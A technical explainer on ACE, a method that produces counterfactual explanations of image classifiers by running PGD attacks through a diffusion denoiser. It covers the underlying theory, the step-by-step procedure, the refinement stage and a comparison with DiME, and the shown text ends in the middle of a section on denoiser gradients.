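# Counterfactual explanations made by attacking an image classifier through a diffusion denoiser

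## Why does attacking a classifier not by itself explain it?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a class, such as "smiling" or "not smiling". Most are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular picture ended up in a particular class. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the picture that the classifier puts in a different class, meant to show a person what the first decision depended on. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) introduced a way of producing such pictures called Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations (ACE). It starts from adversarial attacks, which are techniques for fooling classifiers, and runs them through a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. An attack alone can already change the classifier's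 decision with very small changes to the picture, so the use of a diffusion model needs a reason.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

Write an image as a list $x$ of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has 150,528 of them. The classifier turns $x$ into a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for each class $y$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Its decision is the class with the highest probability. A loss measures how badly the output fits a given class, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy:

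$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

This loss is zero when the classifier gives class $y$ a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Training changes $\theta$ in small steps to lower the average loss over many labelled images. The gradient of the loss determines the direction of each step by giving, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly.

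The same calculation can be used to change the pixels while the weights stay fixed. The gradient $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ has one entry per colour value, and small steps against this gradient turn the picture into one that the classifier puts in class $y$ with more confidence. Attacks and most counterfactual methods for images use this pixel gradient. The "classifier under study" is the trained classifier whose decision someone wants explained, and its weights never change.

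### What a counterfactual has to do

The idea did not begin with images. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, had in mind people on the receiving end of automated decisions. Their example is a refused loan: the applicant earned £30,000, and with an income of £45,000 would have got the money. Such a statement requires no knowledge of the algorithm's insides. It describes the nearest "possible world" in which the decision comes out differently, and finding that world is an optimisation problem. For images, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, write it as

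$$\min_{x'} \; L(\theta, x', y') + \lambda\, d(x, x'),$$

where $y'$ is the class the picture should move to, $d$ measures the distance between the original $x$ and the changed version $x'$, and $\lambda$ sets how much distance costs.

Jeanneret and colleagues list the usual requirements for a counterfactual. It must be valid, meaning that the classifier under study assigns it to the target class. It should stay close to the original and change few things. It should look realistic, because if the picture contains a strange artefact, we can't tell whether the new object or the artefact flipped the decision. The method should also be able to produce several different counterfactuals for one picture. Wachter and colleagues had already argued for this, since the nearest change may be one that an applicant cannot make.

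Counterfactuals are hard to keep realistic. In one experiment, Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam and their race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. They then searched for the smallest change to each student's data that would make the network predict an average grade. The search returned students whose race was 0.3, 0.9 or −0.3. These changes produced the intended prediction, but no such student can exist. The researchers easily fixed this by forcing the variable to be 0 or 1 and searching again. No comparable rule is available for an image's 150,528 colour values, because nearly every value is permissible on its own and only the combination can be wrong.

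The counterfactual closest to the original image may also explain little. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, consider a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious". The smallest change that flips the classifier's decision may be a faint adjustment to unrelated pixels all over the picture, but a person would learn more from an obvious change to the mouth. They also point out that image quality is only a means to an explanation, so an ugly counterfactual that correctly shows which feature the classifier used is more useful than an attractive one that hides it.

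### An attack is almost the same search

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small to see, that someone computes in order to make a classifier change its answer. The standard recipe is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work on robust networks. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), it is still the standard benchmark attack for testing defences. In its targeted form, which aims at a chosen class $y'$, one step is

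$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y')\big), \qquad x^0 = x.$$

The attacker computes the pixel gradient of the loss for the target class at the current image $x^t$. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every colour value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same small amount $\alpha$, up or down, whichever lowers the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any value that differs from the original picture by more than a budget $\epsilon$ or falls outside the range from 0 to 1. The attacker then repeats the process from the new image. The untargeted version uses a plus sign and replaces $y'$ with the true class, which moves the picture away from the right answer without aiming at any particular wrong one. In their training runs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven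 steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 255, so no colour value could move by more than about 3% of its range.

Ordinary classifiers have almost no resistance to adversarial attacks. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, trained one that classified 96.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.0% under a set of strong attacks that could move each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5.

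The attack and the counterfactual search above both lower the loss for a target class while keeping the changed picture near the original. Their only formal difference is that the search penalizes distance from the original, while the attack sets a maximum distance. Augustin and colleagues also use a maximum distance when they define a visual counterfactual as the image within distance $\epsilon$ of the original for which the classifier gives the target class the highest confidence. Wachter and colleagues had already noticed the overlap and called the adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name".

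On an ordinary classifier, though, the result is useless to a person. When Augustin and colleagues ran their search on such a model, confidence in the target class rose immediately, but the search added only high-frequency noise to the picture. Boreiko and colleagues got the same outcome with an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used network. The new picture is valid and very close to the original, but it also looks just like the original. The person who asked why the classifier decided as it did now has two apparently identical pictures with different labels.

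The pixel changes do flip the decision, so it would be wrong to call the noise a false explanation. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a small mathematical model of how this can happen. The data has two classes, +1 and −1, and one strong feature that matches the class 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each of which is independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted very slightly towards the class. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and the shift is 0.03. Each one alone says almost nothing about the class, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class more than 99% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the average and do better than it could with the strong feature alone. If an attacker moves every weak feature by 0.06 in the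 wrong direction, the change is too small to notice next to noise of size 1, but it flips the sign of the average and makes the classifier wrong more than 99% of the time.

The data in this model are invented, and photographs may not behave the same way. Still, Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers of handwritten digits, where the ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label. If large classifiers work similarly, an attack reveals something true about them in a form that people cannot understand.

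### Attacking a robust classifier instead

Before ACE, one way round the problem was to change the classifier. In adversarial training, each round of training first attacks the images and then adjusts the weights to get the attacked images right:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD solves approximately, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Weak features like those in the example above no longer help, because the attacker can reverse them, so the classifier has to rely on features the attacker can't reverse.

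Adversarial training has an unintended side effect. Tsipras and colleagues plotted networks' pixel gradients and found that those of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people notice. They then ran PGD with budgets far larger than those used in training. This gave noisy versions of the original picture on ordinary networks, but on robust networks it gave pictures that often looked like members of another class. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran, 2019) used only gradient steps on one robust classifier's class scores to generate images and fill in missing parts of them.

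People respond to these changes too, even small ones. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people images with small perturbations. Perturbations computed on standard networks left people's category judgements stable, but perturbations in the same size range computed on robust networks changed those judgements strongly and could steer them towards a chosen category.

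So an attack on a robust classifier can serve as a counterfactual, and Boreiko and colleagues used it as one. Their counterfactuals showed that a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, had learned to associate watermarks with Granny Smith apples because of a bias in the training pictures. Eighteen machine-learning researchers judged counterfactuals for 94 target images. For the best version of the method, 63% of the answers said the picture had meaningful features of the target class, but only 38% said it was realistic.

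The more serious objection is that this method explains the robust classifier. A hospital or bank that runs an ordinary classifier wants an explanation of that classifier, but adversarial training produces a different one, with different weights and, by design, different features. In the example with 10,000 weak features, a counterfactual from the robust classifier would show the one strong feature, which the ordinary classifier barely used.

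The owner would also lose accuracy by switching to the robust classifier. The network of Mądry and colleagues got 95.2% of CIFAR-10 right after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The robust ImageNet models that Boreiko and colleagues explained were right about 58% of the time. Newer ones do better, but Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found the robust models 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. The differences ranged from 20.5 points less accurate to 0.4 points more accurate. Part of this loss may be unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, on their invented data, any classifier with 99% accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, because the last few points of accuracy can only come from the weak features.

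Visible changes also do not guarantee that a robust classifier categorizes images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of leading robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and had 60 people choose between the two classes. On the pictures that targeted it, each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time, which is no better than chance, while the majority choice of other people matched at least 85% of the time. These pictures were designed to be hard for those four classifiers. But 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures also agreed with individual people less often (67%) than people agreed with one another (81%).

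### The image manifold and diffusion models

The other way round the problem is to leave the classifier alone and restrict the pictures. Fill in 150,528 colour values at random and the result is static, practically every time. Arrays that look like real photographs make up a tiny part of all possible arrays, and researchers call this part the image manifold. A change is on-manifold if it keeps the picture realistic and off-manifold if it takes the picture away from realistic images. Wachter and colleagues suggested, informally, that attacked images lie slightly outside the space of real ones, so that the search finds a world that is very close but not possible. On this view the cure is to add a condition to the search. Bender and colleagues write it as finding the nearest $x'$ that flips the decision, subject to $x'$ lying on the manifold. (Whether an image can satisfy that condition and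 still be adversarial is a matter of dispute.)

No formula for the manifold exists, so in practice one has to approximate it with a generative model, a network that has learned from examples to produce realistic images. Boreiko and colleagues deliberately avoided this because they wanted explanations that showed the classifier's behaviour without the influence of a second model. The same concern applies to every method that uses a generative model.

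Diffusion models are the generative models that matter here. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, give a compact account of them. A forward process adds a little random noise to a clean image $x_0$ at each of $T$ steps, until nothing but noise is left. Because sums of Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, one can jump to any step $t$ directly:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

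A fixed schedule lowers $\bar\alpha_t$ from nearly 1 to nearly 0. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.9, for example, the picture has 95% of its original contrast and the noise on each colour value has a standard deviation of about 0.32.

The learned part runs the other way. A network receives the noisy image $x_t$ and the step number and estimates the noise $z$; its training consists of doing this for many images at random steps and reducing the squared error. From the estimate one can compute the mean $\mu_t(x_t)$ of the slightly less noisy image that probably came before. The reverse step takes this mean and adds a small random amount:

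$$x_{t-1} = \mu_t(x_t) + \sigma_t z', \qquad z' \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\sigma_t$ sets the size of the fresh noise $z'$. To generate a new picture, one starts from pure noise and takes all $T$ reverse steps.

One can also start from an existing picture, add noise only up to some intermediate step $\tau$, and denoise from there. The noise hides fine detail first, while the layout and large shapes remain visible. The denoiser preserves what is still visible and fills in the rest with detail typical of its training images. The output is nearly identical to the original when $\tau$ is small, but when $\tau$ is large it is a realistic picture that can have little to do with the original. Augustin and colleagues started half-way, at step 100 of 200, and found that this, together with a penalty on distance, kept their counterfactuals close to the original while still allowing meaningful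 changes. Their diffusion model was trained without class labels, so classifier gradients had to supply the features of the target class.

Adding noise to an image and then removing it does not change the weights of the classifier under study, so its accuracy stays the same. Adversarial training made the changes from attacks visible by removing the classifier's dependence on changes that people cannot see. The question behind ACE is whether a denoiser placed in front of an ordinary classifier can also make attacks produce visible changes.

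## How is an attack run through a diffusion denoiser, step by step?

ACE keeps the attack almost unchanged, except that a diffusion model adds noise to the picture and removes it before the classifier under study classifies it. The attack searches for a picture that the classifier puts in the target class after this step, and produces an intermediate picture called the pre-explanation. A refinement stage then denoises the pre-explanation and restores the parts of the original that did not need to change.

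### The objective

Let $F_\tau$ be the filter, meaning the whole operation of adding noise up to step $\tau$ of the diffusion process and then denoising back to a clean image. Jeanneret and colleagues search for

$$\min_{x'} \; L\big(\theta, F_\tau(x'), y'\big) + \lambda\, d(x', x).$$

This is the counterfactual search from the previous section, except that the loss depends on $F_\tau(x')$ instead of $x'$. The distance term still compares the unfiltered picture $x'$ with the original $x$. With two classes, such as "smiling" and "not smiling", the target $y'$ is the opposite of the classifier's current prediction.

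Jeanneret and colleagues use two distances: the sum of the absolute differences between colour values (the $\ell_1$ distance), with $\lambda = 0.001$, and the Euclidean distance ($\ell_2$), with $\lambda = 0.1$. They found that $\ell_1$ gave sparser changes and $\ell_2$ broader ones. The gradients of the two terms may explain the difference. The $\ell_1$ term pulls every changed colour value back towards the original with the same strength, 0.001, however far the value has moved. PGD uses only the sign of the total gradient, so a changed value keeps moving away from the original only while the classifier's loss pushes it there with a strength above 0.001. Where the push is weaker, the value moves back and the change disappears. The $\ell_2$ term pulls hardest on the values that have moved furthest and hardly at all on those that have moved a little, so small changes over a wide area can survive.

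### One iteration of the attack

The attack starts with $x' = x$. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Draw fresh random noise $z$ and jump straight to noise level $\tau$: $x_\tau = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_\tau}\,z$.
2. Run the diffusion model $\tau$ times, from $x_\tau$ to $x_{\tau-1}$ and so on down to $x_0$. This last image is the filtered picture $F_\tau(x')$.
3. Give the filtered picture to the classifier under study and compute the cross-entropy loss for the target class.
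4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to $x'$, going back through the classifier, all $\tau$ denoising steps and the noising step. Add the gradient of the distance term.
5. Move every colour value of $x'$ by a small fixed amount against the sign of the total gradient, and clip the result to the range of valid colours.

The classifier and the attack use colour values from 0 to 1, while the diffusion model uses values from −1 to 1, so the program has to rescale the picture before passing it to the diffusion model and again afterwards.

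Because step 1 draws new noise each time, the loss for the same $x'$ varies slightly between iterations. Over many iterations, the attack lowers the average loss over possible noise draws, and later iterations do little to reinforce a change that works for only one draw.

In step 4, write $J_t$ for the matrix that describes how each colour value of $x_{t-1}$ responds to a small change in each colour value of $x_t$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the classifier's loss is

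$$\nabla_{x'} L = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}\; J_\tau^\top J_{\tau-1}^\top \cdots J_1^\top \; \nabla_{x_0} L(\theta, x_0, y').$$

The last factor is the ordinary pixel gradient, taken at the filtered picture. A plain attack would use it directly, but here every denoising step transforms it before it reaches $x'$. The next section describes how this changes the gradient. The random noise counts as a constant in the calculation. Programs don't build the full matrices, since a single $J_t$ for a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels would have about 2.4 billion entries. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients in training, gives the product directly by working backwards through the network's layers.

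Jeanneret and colleagues run 50 PGD steps without limiting the total change. Their released code uses steps of 1/255 and a nominal limit of 255/255, which is the full range of a colour value. Fifty steps of that size can change a colour value by at most 50/255, or about 20% of its range. That is still more than six times the limit of 8/255 that Mądry and colleagues used for adversarial training. Two other methods succeeded about as often as PGD but needed twice as many iterations. They were the Carlini–Wagner attack and plain gradient descent, which uses the sizes of the gradient's entries as well as their signs.

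### Fitting the gradient into memory

Backpropagation requires the intermediate results of every layer, which the computer normally stores during the forward pass. In ACE, the forward pass runs the diffusion model $\tau$ times, so memory use grows with $\tau$. The diffusion model for CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, has 500 steps. If ACE added noise for a tenth of those steps and removed it one step at a time, each of the 50 PGD steps would take 50 passes through a large network, with the intermediate results of all 50 passes in memory at once.

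Jeanneret and colleagues mainly deal with this by shortening the denoising. A trained diffusion model can skip steps if the formulas for the mean and the added noise account for the longer jumps. For CelebA they keep 50 of the 500 steps, so a tenth of the process takes five passes instead of 50. This loses some image quality, because each pass has to remove more noise.

The released code also offers gradient checkpointing, which saves memory but takes more computing time. The program stores only the images at certain points in the denoising chain. During the backward pass, it recomputes the intermediate results between those points one segment at a time, uses them for the gradient, and discards them. Each recomputation must reuse the noise from the original pass, because different noise would give the gradient for a different filtered picture. In the code's instructions, Jeanneret and colleagues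 strongly recommend processing one picture at a time with several denoising steps per segment, rather than more pictures with one step per segment.

Even with five denoising steps, the method is slow. Fifty iterations of five steps each require 250 forward passes through the diffusion model, and backpropagation adds about 250 backward passes. This probably explains the paper's estimate of about 500 diffusion iterations per explanation.

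### How much noise the filter adds

The setting "5 of 50" says little about how noisy the picture gets. The schedule in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), the paper on which much later work builds, gives a useful illustration. It has 1,000 steps, and the variance $\beta_s$ of the noise added at step $s$ rises in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02. The share of the original variance that remains after $t$ steps is

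$$\bar\alpha_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} (1 - \beta_s).$$

The first 100 values of $\beta_s$ add up to about 0.109, and the product comes to $\bar\alpha_{100} \approx 0.897$. This is close to the earlier example of 0.9, so the picture is again scaled by about 0.95 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Relative to the picture, the noise is about $0.32 / 0.95 \approx 0.34$. The diffusion model's colour values run from −1 to 1, so one unit equals 127.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. On that scale, the filter adds noise with a standard deviation of $0.34 \times 127.5$, or roughly 43, to every colour value. This is plainly visible and several times larger than a typical adversarial perturbation.

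Implementations usually rescale the noise schedule for models with fewer steps, so that the same fraction of the chain gives about the same noise. The comparison below of settings for the four kinds of pictures assumes this rescaling.

| Pictures | Size in pixels | Steps in the full chain | Steps kept | Steps run ($\tau$) | Illustrative noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | 128 × 128 | 500 | 50 | 5 | 43/255 |
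| CelebA-HQ faces | 256 × 256 | 500 | 25 | 5 | 92/255 |
| ImageNet photographs | 256 × 256 | 1,000 | 25 | 5 | 92/255 |
| Driving scenes | 512 × 256 | 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 22/255 |

So $\tau = 5$ adds different amounts of noise for different datasets, about four times as much for ImageNet as for driving scenes. The real values are probably somewhat lower than those in the table, because the diffusion library behind the code spaces the kept steps evenly from the first step to the last, which puts the fifth of the 50 kept steps at step 42 of 500 instead of step 50. With this correction, the noise is about 36/255 for CelebA, 75/255 for CelebA-HQ and ImageNet, and 18/255 for driving scenes.

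Jeanneret and colleagues chose $\tau$ by trial, adjusting it until a picture and its filtered version looked alike and the classifier under study classified both the same way. Matching classifications matter because if the filter alone could flip the decision, a flipped picture would be little help in working out what the attack had to change. The team judged the visual likeness by eye and reports no numerical criterion for it. They also set $\lambda$ by looking at the results, and suggest that users adjust such settings for individual pictures.

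The filter uses only the early steps of the noise process, so the diffusion model doesn't need to be able to generate images from pure noise. For the driving scenes, Jeanneret and colleagues trained a model on only the first 250 of 1,000 steps, which allowed them to use a smaller network. This model can denoise a slightly noisy street scene, though it can't generate one from pure noise.

### Which picture does the attack return?

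Each iteration involves two pictures, the attacked one and its filtered version, and the paper is inconsistent about which is the pre-explanation. The printed algorithm returns the filtered picture (read literally, the one computed before the last PGD step, because the loop then updates the attacked picture without filtering it again). But the text defines the pre-explanation as the $x'$ that minimises the objective, which is the unfiltered picture. A later experiment also compares pre-explanations with versions that have gone through the diffusion model, which would be odd if the pre-explanations were already filtered.

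The code shows that the pre-explanation is the unfiltered picture. Its main program joins the denoiser and the classifier into a single model and attacks that model, so the picture that PGD changes is the input to the filter. The program saves the result as the pre-explanation and only then adds noise for refinement. Jeanneret and colleagues' project page also shows the pre-explanation and the "filtered explanation" side by side as separate pictures, and they state in their conference slides that they attack the image before filtering.

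An unfiltered pre-explanation contains everything that PGD put into it, including any pattern that the denoiser would have removed. The loss depended only on the filtered picture, so it did not particularly favour such patterns, but only the weak distance penalty acted to remove them. When the classifier is shown the pre-explanation directly, a flip may therefore be partly due to changes that would not survive the filter. Jeanneret and colleagues observed unrealistic artefacts in pre-explanations. The unfiltered picture is better for locating the change, however, because the filter slightly alters the entire image, including hair and background, while the attack changes mainly what helps to reach the target class.

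### Refinement

Refinement begins by deciding where the picture may change:

1. For each pixel, add up the absolute differences between the original and the pre-explanation over the three colour channels.
2. Divide by the largest such sum in the picture, so that the values run from 0 to 1.
3. Replace each value with the largest value in the surrounding square of 15 by 15 pixels. This operation, called dilation, makes the marked areas larger.
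4. Put a pixel in the mask $m$ if its value is above a threshold.

The threshold is 0.15 for CelebA and ImageNet and between 0.05 and 0.15 for the other pictures, depending on the distance and the attribute. Suppose the most strongly changed pixel moved by the full 50/255 in all three channels, for a sum of 150/255. With a threshold of 0.15, the mask then includes every pixel whose changes add up to more than 22.5/255, along with its neighbours up to seven pixels away. Refinement discards weaker changes outside these areas. Because the threshold is relative to the largest change, the mask is empty only if the attack changed nothing.

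The program then adds noise to the pre-explanation up to level $\tau$ and denoises it again. Before every denoising step it replaces the area outside the mask with the original picture, noised to the same level:

$$\tilde{x}_t = m \cdot x_t + (1-m)\cdot\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z\big), \qquad x_{t-1} = \mu_t(\tilde{x}_t) + \sigma_t z'.$$

The diffusion model therefore always works on a complete picture, such as the altered mouth in its original face, and can adjust the altered part to its surroundings. After the last step, the code copies the original pixels back outside the mask, so only the area inside the mask can differ from the original. The denoiser can change colour values there by more than 50/255, because that limit on PGD applies only to the pre-explanation.

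Following the printed version of refinement would cause two problems. It computes the mask after adding noise to the pre-explanation, while the code computes it before. With noise as strong as in the illustration, nearly every pixel would differ from the original by more than the threshold, so the mask would cover almost the whole picture. The printed version also omits the final copying step. Without that step, the area outside the mask would be a denoised approximation of the original.

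The technique comes from inpainting, the task of filling in a missing part of a picture. *RePaint* (Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues, 2022) showed that a diffusion model can do this without special training. Each step combines the known area from a noised copy of the given picture with the missing area from the model's output. With this method alone, the model filled a gap in a picture of a dog with fur that matched the coat but made no sense as part of the animal. Lugmayr and colleagues attribute such failures to adding noise to the known pixels without taking into account what the model has generated next to them. Each step brings the two areas closer to agreement, but the mismatch returns at the next one, and the steps towards the end are too small to correct mistakes. They therefore add noise to the combined picture and denoise it again, repeating this ten times in the final version.

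Neither ACE's printed algorithm nor its code includes this repetition. Omitting it is probably less harmful in ACE than in RePaint, because RePaint generates the missing area from pure noise, while ACE's refinement adds only a moderate amount of noise to a pre-explanation whose layout is already complete. The ACE paper includes no experiment that adds the repetition to refinement, so the effect on the edges of the mask is unknown.

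Refinement uses new noise that wasn't part of the attack and restores some original pixels that the attack had changed, so the final picture may return to its old class. To check for this, the code gives both the pre-explanation and the finished counterfactual to the classifier under study without filtering them first. Refinement also uses the same shortened denoising as the attack. When Jeanneret and colleagues instead denoised pre-explanations with all the steps of the diffusion model, fewer ended up in the target class. They had expected this because the attack was tuned to the shortened version.

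### Attacking first and denoising afterwards

Attacking the classifier directly and denoising the result once at the end would take much less computation. No gradient would have to pass through the diffusion model, and the whole explanation would take five denoising steps instead of hundreds. The released code has an option that does this by removing the denoiser from the attack but keeping refinement.

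The two procedures solve different problems. The one that needs less computation minimises $L(\theta, x', y')$ and applies the denoising filter only to the result, so its search does not favour changes that the filter will preserve. If the filter removes the attack's faint noise, the picture returns to its original class and there is no counterfactual. If some of the noise survives and still flips the decision, a person looking at the picture still sees no reason for the flip. ACE minimises $L(\theta, F_\tau(x'), y')$, so a change that the filter erases does not lower the loss, and the search has to find changes that remain effective after filtering. These changes may still be invisible, and experiments are needed to show whether they are meaningful.

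### Steering the generation instead

*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022), published the year before ACE, combined a classifier and a diffusion model differently. Its method, DiME, adds much more noise to the original picture than ACE does and then steers the denoising towards the target class, rather than attacking the picture itself. The counterfactual is therefore a new picture generated from the noisy original.

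DiME runs 60 of 200 kept steps, or 30% of the full chain. On the illustrative schedule this corresponds to noise of about 157/255 relative to the picture, compared with 43/255 for ACE on the same CelebA faces. Write $z_t$ for the noisy picture at step $t$, and $\mu(z_t)$ and $\Sigma(z_t)$ for the mean and variance of the ordinary denoising step. DiME shifts the mean against the gradient of a loss:

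$$z_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(z_t) - \Sigma(z_t)\,\nabla_{z_t} L,\; \Sigma(z_t)\big).$$

The loss combines the classifier's cross-entropy for the target class, a perceptual distance that measures how different the new picture looks from the original, and a small penalty on pixel differences. If the finished picture does not flip the classifier's prediction, DiME starts again with more weight on the cross-entropy. It tries at most three weights.

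The difficulty is that the classifier under study has only ever been trained on clean pictures, and $z_t$ is noisy. At every step DiME therefore makes a temporary clean picture $\hat{x}_t$ by denoising $z_t$ all the way down without steering, and computes the loss on that. Carrying the gradient back from $\hat{x}_t$ to $z_t$ would mean going through up to 60 passes of the diffusion model, which Jeanneret and colleagues ruled out because of the memory it would take. They used a shortcut based on the formula for adding noise, $z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat{x}_t + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. If the noise $\epsilon$ stays fixed, a small change in $z_t$ corresponds to a change in $\hat{x}_t$ that is $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ times as large, and so

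$$\nabla_{z_t} L \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\, \nabla_{\hat{x}_t} L.$$

The right-hand side is the classifier's ordinary pixel gradient multiplied by a number, without any of the matrices $J_t$ from ACE's gradient. In DiME the diffusion model cleans up the image after each gradient step, while in ACE it also affects the direction of the step. ACE's code has the comment "We do not recommend it" on its option to use DiME's shortcut.

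The temporary clean pictures are essential to DiME. Jeanneret and colleagues compared several variants of the method on a small random subset of CelebA. The full version flipped the classifier's decision for 97.9% of the pictures. Applying the classifier directly to the noisy pictures reduced this to 19.7%, and reusing the gradient from the original picture at every step reduced it to 70.0%. Denoising with no steering still flipped the decision for 8.6% of the pictures, so at DiME's noise level the denoiser alone sometimes changes what the classifier responds to. ACE's lower noise level is meant to prevent this.

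Producing the clean pictures also takes a lot of computation. One takes 60 passes, the next 59, and so on, for a total of $60 \times 61 / 2 = 1{,}830$ passes, which agrees with the paper's figure of about 1,800 per explanation. The paper counts about 500 for ACE, the newer method, which makes it 3.6 times faster even though it backpropagates through the denoiser.

DiME also regenerates the whole picture, so details unrelated to the decision can change. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that it altered pendants slightly and failed to reproduce the exact shape of hands. ACE always has an attacked version of the original picture, so it can compute a mask and restore everything outside the mask. The stronger noise has the advantage that repeated runs of DiME on the same face produce more diverse counterfactuals than repeated runs of ACE, although part of that variety comes from backgrounds and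 other areas that should stay unchanged in an explanation.

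## Why would the denoiser turn invisible noise into visible changes?

In ACE, the classifier's pixel gradient passes back through one matrix $J_t$ for each denoising step before it changes the picture. For an ideal denoiser, the combined effect of these matrices can be derived exactly. Together they shrink changes that don't occur among real images and let through those that do.

### What an ideal denoiser computes

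Dividing the noisy picture by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}$ restores its contrast and leaves $y = x + \sigma z$, where $x$ is the clean picture, $z$ is Gaussian noise and $\sigma = \sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_\tau)/\bar\alpha_\tau}$. In the earlier illustration for CelebA faces, $\sigma$ was 0.34 on the diffusion model's pixel scale, which runs from −1 to 1.

Many clean pictures could have produced the same $y$. Training reduces the squared error of the model's estimate, and the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the possible clean pictures, weighted by how probable each one is given $y$. An ideal denoiser therefore computes

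$$D(y) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid y] = y + \sigma^2\, \nabla_y \log p_\sigma(y),$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the probability density of noisy pictures. The second equality is Tweedie's formula. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes it as nudging the noisy picture by a step of size $\sigma^2$ towards where noisy pictures are more common. According to *Physics Matters in PnP* (2026), Robbins derived the version for single numbers and credited Tweedie, and Miyasawa discovered the formula independently.

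An attack depends on how the output responds when the input changes slightly. Given $y$, the weight of a possible clean picture $x$ is proportional to $p(x)\exp(-\|y-x\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. Moving $y$ by a small amount $\delta$ multiplies that weight by about $1 + (x - D(y))^\top \delta/\sigma^2$, so pictures that differ from the average in the direction of $\delta$ gain weight and the others lose it. The average then moves by

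$$D(y+\delta) - D(y) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid y]\;\delta.$$

The denoiser's derivative is thus the covariance of the possible clean pictures divided by the noise variance. *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025) traces the underlying identity to Hatsell and Nolte in 1971, and Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, give a full derivation. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the attacked picture is

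$$\nabla_{x'} L = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid y]\;\nabla L(\theta, D(y), y').$$

If a pattern is nearly the same in all the plausible clean pictures, the covariance in that direction is close to zero, and so that part of the gradient nearly vanishes. The covariance matrix also spreads the gradient between pixels. Suppose the classifier's gradient would brighten one pixel at the corner of a mouth. Across the faces that could have produced the noisy image, that pixel varies together with its neighbours, because a smile changes all of them, so the gradient becomes a coordinated change to the whole corner.

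### A picture made of two numbers

Take an invented "picture" with two coordinates. Real data vary along the first with a standard deviation of 1 and along the second with a standard deviation of 0.01, both Gaussian and independent. The first coordinate runs along the manifold and the second runs across it. For such data the ideal denoiser multiplies a change in each coordinate by

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2},$$

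where $s$ is the coordinate's standard deviation. With noise of 0.34 it keeps about 0.90 of a change along the manifold and about 0.0009 of a change across it. Splitting the denoising into several steps makes no difference for Gaussian data, because the factors for the separate steps multiply to the same number.

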